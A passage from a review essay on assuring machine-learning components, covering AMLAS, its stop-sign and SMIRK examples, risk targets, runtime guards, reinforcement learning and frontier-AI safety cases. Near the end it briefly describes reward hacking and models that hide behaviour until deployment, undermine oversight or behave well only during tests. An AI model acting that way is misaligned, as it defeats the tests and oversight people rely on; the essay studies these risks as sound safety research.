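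Paterson and colleagues say that the team must justify its threshold by showing that it satisfies all three component requirements, so a team that did this properly would reject 0.90. They do not show this for their own example, however. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would rule out the detector in the calculation, because average precision cannot exceed the largest share of signs that a detector can find. But the higher threshold would not guarantee 95% detection at the confidence setting used on the road.

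Position is a separate problem, because the score counts a detection as correct if the predicted box overlaps the true box enough, while the limit on position error is 1.2 metres. Paterson and colleagues propose using the development images to show that a box with too little overlap also breaks this limit. This appears to be backwards, since the team needs to know that every box with enough overlap is within the limit.

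AMLAS provides two main ways to validate the translation. Experts can review it, or engineers can simulate a car whose detector just meets the ML safety requirements. Many different detectors would score 0.90, so a useful simulation would include the most dangerous of them. Paterson and colleagues still list the choice of precise metrics for ML safety requirements as an open question.

### Data in place of a detailed specification

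The average precision must also hold across a range of conditions, which Paterson and colleagues set out in six lists:

- **Rain:** none, low, medium or high
- **Fog:** none, low, medium or high
- **Angle of glare:** none, 0, 30 or 60
- **Ambient light:** normal, bright or dark
- **Sign obscured:** none, 10% or 50%
- **Damage to the sign:** none, minor or severe

No programmer writes rules for such cases, so the data partly serve as a detailed specification, and AMLAS applies the concern of Principle 2 a second time. The team writes data requirements and has to justify that they preserve the intent of the ML safety requirements. As in the earlier York work, the data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

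For a dataset to be complete, Paterson and colleagues require samples of every viable combination of the listed conditions. The lists give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones, though the paper does not state this figure. One image of each would give little evidence of how often the detector works in that combination. A hundred of each would mean 172,800 images of stop signs alone, and the lists leave out snow, dirt on the lens and every level of obscuration between 10% and 50%. In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues work through a similar case with 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obscuration, or 16,856 combinations. They concede that completeness is impossible for most practical systems and say the team should instead find the gaps and explain why they are acceptable.

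The example also shows how a dataset can meet a requirement without serving the requirement's purpose. The car is for British roads, but the images come from Germany. Paterson and colleagues have the team remove signs that Britain does not use, which meets the requirement that all signs be found on UK roads. The remaining images would still show traffic driving on the right, with most signs on that side too. For balance, Paterson and colleagues require equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code, the official British guide for road users. Some wildlife warnings are too rare, so the team merges them into a single class. This may be harmless for a stop-sign detector, but it changes what is being counted, and judging whether that matters requires knowing why the requirement exists.

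Principle 2 still applies in AMLAS, but reviewers compare requirements with data instead of comparing one level of design with the next.

### Principle 3: tests and proofs

During the learning stage, developers train many candidate models and try them on internal test data. In the stop-sign example, they choose YOLO, a widely used type of object detector, and may start from a model already trained for a self-driving truck. They compare the candidates' rates of missed and false detections and record why they chose one. This comparison uses the component requirements directly, so it might reveal a detector that meets the average precision target but misses too many signs.

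Independent testers then verify the chosen model with their own data, as in the earlier York pattern. They add images from the extremes of the listed conditions and from combinations of conditions that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The two versions of AMLAS differ on how much these tests should cover. The 2021 guidance says that verification evidence must clearly cover the relevant conditions and combinations of them. Paterson and colleagues say that verification data need not be complete or balanced, because the data should concentrate on realistic cases likely to cause trouble. That is a sensible way to look for failures, but the failure rate on deliberately difficult images does not estimate the rate in ordinary driving.

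Fog badly affects the car's sensors, so Paterson and colleagues want to show that the detector performs in fog at least as well as a highly competent driver. They propose using DeepCert, a tool that adds increasing amounts of simulated fog to the verification images. In their illustrative graph, average precision falls below 0.90 once the fog level passes 0.5. If normal operation never involves thicker fog than this, the team can argue that the detector meets its requirement. That argument still requires relating 0.5 on the tool's scale to visibility on a real road, and the comparison with a driver would need evidence of how drivers perform in the same fog.

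DeepCert can also support a mathematical proof that no amount of simulated fog below a given level will change the model's classification of a particular image. The proof covers every level in that range, including those a test would skip. But it applies only to the images the team checked, and it depends on the simulation being a good model of fog.

Many other proofs concern only small changes to individual pixels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a proof that the classification of one image stays the same if pixel values change by less than 0.06. Such a proof provides little evidence about performance in rain, which alters an image in patterns that a limit on each pixel does not describe. Proofs are more informative when the inputs have a direct physical meaning. For example, a neural network version of the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS Xu takes a few quantities such as distance and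 speed as inputs, and researchers have checked it to ensure that it does not give inconsistent alerts. Paterson and colleagues add that current proof methods cannot handle networks as large as those in many industrial applications.

Principle 3 therefore needs no rewording, but its evidence is weaker than the word "satisfied" suggests.

### Principle 4: errors that nobody specified

The 2021 guidance addresses Principle 4 most directly in the requirements stage. Hawkins and colleagues require a detailed safety analysis of the model's outputs, with any new failure modes reported to the engineers responsible for the whole system. They also ask the team to look for "emergent behaviour", which analysts could not have identified at system level, and to write new safety requirements for any that could be hazardous. This is close to the software hazard analysis that the 2013 paper found lacking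 in the standards.

However, a neural network has no readable design to examine for side effects, so an analyst can list the wrong answers it might give but usually cannot see which inputs would produce them. Hawkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that predicts a car's stopping distance from the weather. In tests at evenly spaced values, it is safe at all but three isolated points. The testers would have to collect more data around those points, and other failures could lie between the tested values.

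The deployment stage provides a second defence. In 2021 its central document was an "erroneous behaviour log", in which the team listed the errors it expected in the model's inputs and outputs, so that engineers could design the system to tolerate them. For example, a pedestrian who passes behind another object may briefly disappear from the detector's output. The car can ignore a gap of a few frames because a real pedestrian could not have vanished in that time. The guidance also required the system to monitor the model's outputs and internal states during operation.

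By 2025 a "deployment assumptions log" had replaced it. The log records the conditions that must still hold for the earlier evidence to apply, including the hardware, sensors, software libraries and kinds of input. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library than the one the developers used. Converting the model for that library reduces the precision of its stored numbers and may make it less accurate, so the team repeats the verification tests on the car's hardware.

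The two logs reveal different problems. An assumptions log would expose the change of library, which a list of predicted errors might miss. But it would not expose a model misreading an ordinary image while every assumption holds. Paterson and colleagues do not repeat the 2021 guidance's instructions to analyse the model's outputs and search for emergent behaviour. Their paper is much shorter than the guidance, so they may have cut the instructions to save space rather than because they changed their minds. Even so, a team working from the paper alone would have less help with Principle 4.

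Paterson and colleagues say more about monitoring, which they divide into online and offline. Online monitoring compares the component's performance in use with its safety requirements, and the system switches to another component or mode if performance is too poor. Offline monitoring looks for changes that cast doubt on the requirements themselves, as happened when clinical use of a prostate cancer system revealed hazards that its designers had missed. Online monitoring is difficult for a stop-sign detector because a car on the road has no correct answers to check its detections against, so it cannot calculate its average precision. It has to rely on indirect signs, such as disagreement between frames or images unlike the training data. Paterson and colleagues list how to develop adequate monitoring as one of their open questions.

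### Principle 4+1: confidence without levels

AMLAS has no integrity levels. It addresses confidence through the arguments about data and training and repeated requests to justify that something is "sufficient".

The clearest link to risk is a note in the 2021 guidance saying that the independence of verification should be "proportionate to the criticality of the ML model". For a less critical model, it might be enough to keep the development and verification data separate. For a more critical one, the two datasets might come from different hospitals, and the testers from a different team or organisation. The note does not specify how critical a model must be to need the stricter arrangement. Paterson and colleagues insist on independent verification but do not vary the degree of independence with criticality.

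Risk also affects the targets in AMLAS, since a more dangerous failure should lead to a stricter requirement. But a strict target doesn't guarantee strong evidence that a model meets it. If a detector finds the sign in 95 of 100 independent test images, a standard 95% confidence interval puts its true detection rate between about 89% and 98%. With 9,500 successes in 10,000 images, the interval narrows to between 94.6% and 95.4%. Both results match a 95% target, but Principle 4+1 would require the larger test where the risk justified it. AMLAS calls for the team to justify its test data but sets no sample size or confidence level.

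A team that wants firmer rules than AMLAS provides can consult the objectives for autonomous systems published by the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network. The document includes a comparison with AMLAS and discusses how the choice of techniques should vary with criticality. It gives a two-level scheme as an example to help practitioners devise their own, so two teams with equally dangerous components could still reach different answers about how much evidence is enough.

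## Applications, criticism and newer kinds of AI, 2022 to 2026

### A braking system in a simulator

The fullest outside trial of AMLAS came from Sweden. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present a complete safety case for SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians. They believe this is the first complete use of AMLAS by anyone outside the York team that developed it, though that team gave them a workshop on the method.

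SMIRK operates on rural roads in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real car. Radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A YOLO detector uses the camera image to decide whether the object is a pedestrian, and a second network, the "safety cage", rejects images that look unlike the training data. The team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and braking for something else, such as a traffic cone. A driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but cannot counteract false braking.

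The team verified the detector on 208,884 simulated images, having saved the images of children for this stage.

| Measure | Required | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The detector alone fails the requirement on false detections. Adding the cage reduces false detections enough for the system to meet all three requirements, but it increases another hazard, as the number of pedestrians missed within 80 metres rises from 210 to 2,972.

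Borg and colleagues calculated the detection percentages by dividing the correct detections by all the images, including about 5,900 with no pedestrian. Among images that contain a pedestrian, the rates are 99.9% without the cage and 98.0% with it. The complete system found only 78% of partly hidden pedestrians, but this barely affects the overall rate because just 1,031 images showed one.

The team then tested the whole braking system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared together at least once. SMIRK avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, it recognised the pedestrian in the first possible frame, but the person was only 15 or 20 metres away. In one of these, the car hit a running pedestrian at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. SMIRK still met its top-level requirement in both tests, because the requirement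 was to start braking when a collision was imminent.

The researchers' complaints are more about the work of applying AMLAS than about its logic. Even for this very restricted setting, the method required 34 artefacts and produced a large safety case. The simulator made images easy to produce, but they contained only what developers had put in them, so they included few objects that the detector might mistake for a person. Industrial partners were so wary of liability that the researchers largely removed the record of who had contributed what, which they accept weakens the study.

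### York's own cases, and official guidance

Paterson and colleagues summarise three more applications, all involving York researchers. In 2023 Hawkins and three co-authors applied the full method to a satellite system that detects wildfires and sends alerts. They focused their argument on two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one, and traced how each is controlled through the AMLAS stages.

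Festor and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The first two stages, scoping and requirements, were the hardest because both the illness and the hospital setting are complex and uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what would make a treatment unsafe before they could work out how the model might contribute to one. They then turned their conclusions into requirements and constraints, including some on how the model learned.

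The third system helps to diagnose prostate cancer and is already in clinical use, with trials under way. Deployment revealed a hazard that the designers had not identified. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on the map it produced. This would count as a success if only correct diagnoses were measured. The team had to reopen its hazard analysis, which Principle 1 requires.

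The four cases are good evidence that teams can follow AMLAS and that doing so reveals gaps. They do not compare accident rates with and without AMLAS, and SMIRK has never been on a road. Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability", mostly for supervised learning.

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge critics who find no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation and say that industries adopt them because they seem reasonable. They also acknowledge that a safety case can become a paper exercise, a danger that a review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

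Official bodies have nevertheless taken an interest. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS has supported guidance from Dstl and the English National Health Service (NHS), as well as ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles. The NHS link is the most direct, since the NHS publishes a healthcare supplement to AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues do not identify which provisions of the Dstl guidance or ISO/PAS 8800 came from their method, so its influence on them is hard to judge.

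### From a test score to a level of risk

Borg and colleagues took their 93% target from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes that aviation guidance does not explain how to derive a model's target score from an acceptable level of risk. Aviation engineers set failure probabilities for hardware, but for software they rely on rigorous development. Pai expects regulators to require both for learned components.

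Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Losing the warning is a minor failure because the pilots should be watching for signs anyway, so the allowed rate is once in 1,000 flight hours. Dividing this allowance among the system's parts and adjusting for an average of two signs per flight gives the learned component an allowed failure probability of 0.0002.

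The detector must find the sign within 85 metres, at a taxiing speed of up to 30 knots, but does not have to find it in every image. The aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and needs another 20 metres to stop, which leaves about 1.2 seconds for detection. The component examines 12 images in that time and confirms a sign if it detects one in enough of them. Pai proposes a method to derive that threshold, and the acceptable chance of a miss in each image, from the overall target.

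The following calculation, which is not Pai's, shows why the step is difficult. Suppose the detector misses a sign in 10% of images, and the component needs six detections out of 12. If the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more is about 0.00005, well within the target. But if a miss has a lasting cause, such as faded paint, the detector may fail on all 12 images. The chance of missing the sign could then approach 10%, or 500 times the target, even though the detector's score on single images is the same.

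Pai also points out that a trained model which has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so, like ordinary software, it does not fail at random. The probability of failure is the combined probability of meeting any of the inputs that the model gets wrong:

P(failure) = sum of P(x) over every input x that the model gets wrong

A test score estimates this probability only if each kind of input appears about as often in the test as in service. SMIRK's data do not meet this condition, because the team designed the mix of ages and sexes to resemble that of pedestrians killed in Sweden, then added more women to reduce possible bias. These choices may be justified, but the resulting detection rate does not estimate how often the system would detect the pedestrians a car ordinarily meets.

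York's answer is that AMLAS was never meant to be used alone. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) places it within SACE, a larger method that produces a safety case for the whole autonomous system. Engineers using SACE identify hazards one scenario at a time, then have to argue that they have covered enough scenarios. They also trace individual failures, such as a missed object, to their effects on the system. This rightly makes Principle 1 a system-level responsibility, but somebody still has to do the sort of calculation that Pai describes.

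### How much confidence is possible

Even a well-chosen score does not settle how far to trust the argument built on it, which is the question behind Principle 4+1. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) use "assurance uncertainty" to mean a lack of knowledge about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. This uncertainty may concern the evidence, the reasoning, the main claim, or whether the argument will remain true as conditions change.

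They adopt a four-level scale of uncertainty. At the first level, the uncertainty comes from chance variation in the world. At the second, it concerns how strongly the evidence supports a claim, which statisticians can express as a confidence interval. At the third, it concerns whether the evidence is complete. At the fourth, nobody can assume they understand how the system and its surroundings fit together, and reliable numbers are no longer available.

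More testing of the same kind helps mainly with the first two levels. SMIRK's 158,066 verification images within 80 metres give a very narrow confidence interval, but another million from the same simulator would not show how well the simulator represents a real road. Some researchers have tried to calculate a single confidence figure for a whole safety case. Burton and Herd object that such methods need a reliable figure for each part of the argument, and that many of these figures have to come from human judgement. They recommend combining numerical evidence with qualitative argument, and continuing to revise both after deployment.

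Burton, by then at York, returned to the problem with Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. They still find gaps that engineers must close before autonomous AI systems can match the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. They propose a combination of extensions to existing methods, which they say "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps. Such a modest claim from researchers who favour the approach suggests that Principle 4+1 remains the hardest of the five to satisfy.

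### Guards around the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, respond to the same uncertainty by trying to make safety depend as little as possible on the learned component. They write that the most critical computer systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. By a standard statistical rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion tests without a failure. Engineers have traditionally supplemented testing with an almost complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for a trained model because its workings are too opaque.

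They therefore prefer to surround the learned component with guards, which are simpler systems that check its behaviour during operation and intervene if it is unsafe. A guard might block any command that would take a robot outside fixed limits on speed and distance. If a guard itself needs machine learning, a still simpler guard checks it, and the chain should end in conventional software that engineers can fully assure. Designers can add components that are unlikely to fail in the same way, or divide the operating conditions into small, well-defined sets. They should also plan for failure, for example by making a train stop when it develops a fault.

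The main difficulty is perception. A guard that stops a car from hitting other vehicles has to locate them, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is hard without machine learning. SMIRK's safety cage, a learned guard of this kind, rejected more than 2,700 pedestrians whom the detector had correctly found.

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast their approach with one that seeks assurance in the learned component itself, through careful training and testing. AMLAS can be read as mostly an example of the second approach. The two approaches are compatible, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect real systems to need both. York's whole-system argument also provides for backup equipment, monitoring and human control. The practical disagreement is over how much weight evidence about the model should carry in a safety case. Where a simple guard is available, Bloomfield and Rushby's case for relying on it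 is strong, because designers can apply all five principles to it in their original form.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for the results, and an algorithm adjusts its behaviour to earn more. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to this kind of learning as AMLAS-RL. The agent generates its own experience, so there are no fixed datasets to inspect, and the data stage instead produces plans for training, internal testing and verification. If the agent trains in a simulator, the team has to justify the simulator much as it would justify data.

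The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in eight unsafe zones. Its reward rises as it gets closer to the goal, and falls by 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and by 10 for a collision. Independent testers ran 500 trials from random positions and another 250 that began close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Required | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
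|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle passed the general tests but failed two requirements near the obstacle, and they advise returning to the data stage. The result for unsafe zones supports this. The evidence on reaching the goal is less conclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 65% for the general tests and from 52% to 64% for the targeted tests, so neither result is enough to show whether the true rate is above 60%.

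The example also shows how easily a team can lose the intent of a requirement, which is the concern of Principle 2. The original requirement limits the vehicle to 20 time steps in an unsafe zone, but the tests measure the average per mission, so a vehicle could pass while exceeding the limit on many individual missions. The paper also gives formal properties for checking a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. As printed, these swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a slip in the text, since the published results fit the intended meaning, but a reviewer who checked only that each requirement had a matching formula would miss it.

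In reinforcement learning, the reward may also fail to capture what the designers intended. "Reward hacking" occurs when an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers did not want. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which might endanger the goods it carries. Principle 4 clearly applies to such behaviour. They recommend tests designed to expose it and logs of whole sequences of actions, since a single action may look harmless. They also suggest overriding unsafe actions with a predefined safe one, which amounts to the kind of guard that Bloomfield and Rushby favour.

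Principle 1 needs the least change. The scoping stage is the same as in AMLAS, and the system's safety requirements apply directly to this agent because it controls the entire vehicle.

### Models without a fixed use

Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS is mainly for traditional learned components, not large language models. People can use a large language model for almost anything involving text, so it has no single operating context from which engineers could derive hazards. Safety cases for the most advanced general-purpose models, often called frontier AI, have therefore developed separately. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how these safety cases have spread since 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. Relating these cases to the York principles is again an interpretation.

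Most of these cases start from dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, rather than from the hazards of Principle 1. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early cases would rely on "inability arguments", which say that a model is safe because it cannot do these things. Once a model crosses the threshold for a dangerous capability, its developers have to argue instead that the capability will not cause unacceptable harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) grades sixteen possible arguments by how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would apply to very powerful systems, and gives none of them full marks on all three.

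Principle 2 applies to the thresholds. One of Google DeepMind's examples is a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Testers have to decide what counts as significant help and who counts as a non-expert, then find tasks that measure that help. A score on biology questions might be easy to obtain but fail to reflect the danger, just as average precision can fail to reflect missed stop signs.

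Principle 4 becomes central. Habli and colleagues point to draft safety cases about models that might hide their behaviour until deployment or undermine human oversight. In conventional software, unrequested behaviour is one more hazard to find. In these models, it could also invalidate the evidence for Principle 3, because a model that behaved well only during tests would pass them. Developers would therefore need to address Principle 4 to some extent before they could rely on their test results.

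On Principle 4+1, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that the main claim of a safety case is often a yes-or-no statement, such as that deploying the system poses no unacceptable risk. The evidence often does not allow developers to say this outright.

Habli and colleagues have a different objection, which is that these cases assess a model apart from any particular place of use. A hospital assistant that invents a drug dose may harm a patient without having any of the capabilities on the usual lists. The BIG argument, whose name stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", therefore combines four parts:

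- An ethics argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness.
- A system argument, based on SACE, covers the product or service in which the model operates.
- An argument based on AMLAS covers models trained for a specific purpose.
- A separate argument covers general-purpose models, with evidence from capability tests, outside audits and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

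This restores much of Principle 1, because once a model has a definite job, engineers can again ask what would happen if it did that job wrongly. It does not help a developer who releases a model before anyone knows what its jobs will be. Similarly, a guard can recognise an error only if somebody has defined safe behaviour. For general-purpose AI, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore put more weight on resilience, the ability to recover after something goes wrong. They add that recovery does not help where the harm would be irreversible, although the same techniques could give early warning of it.
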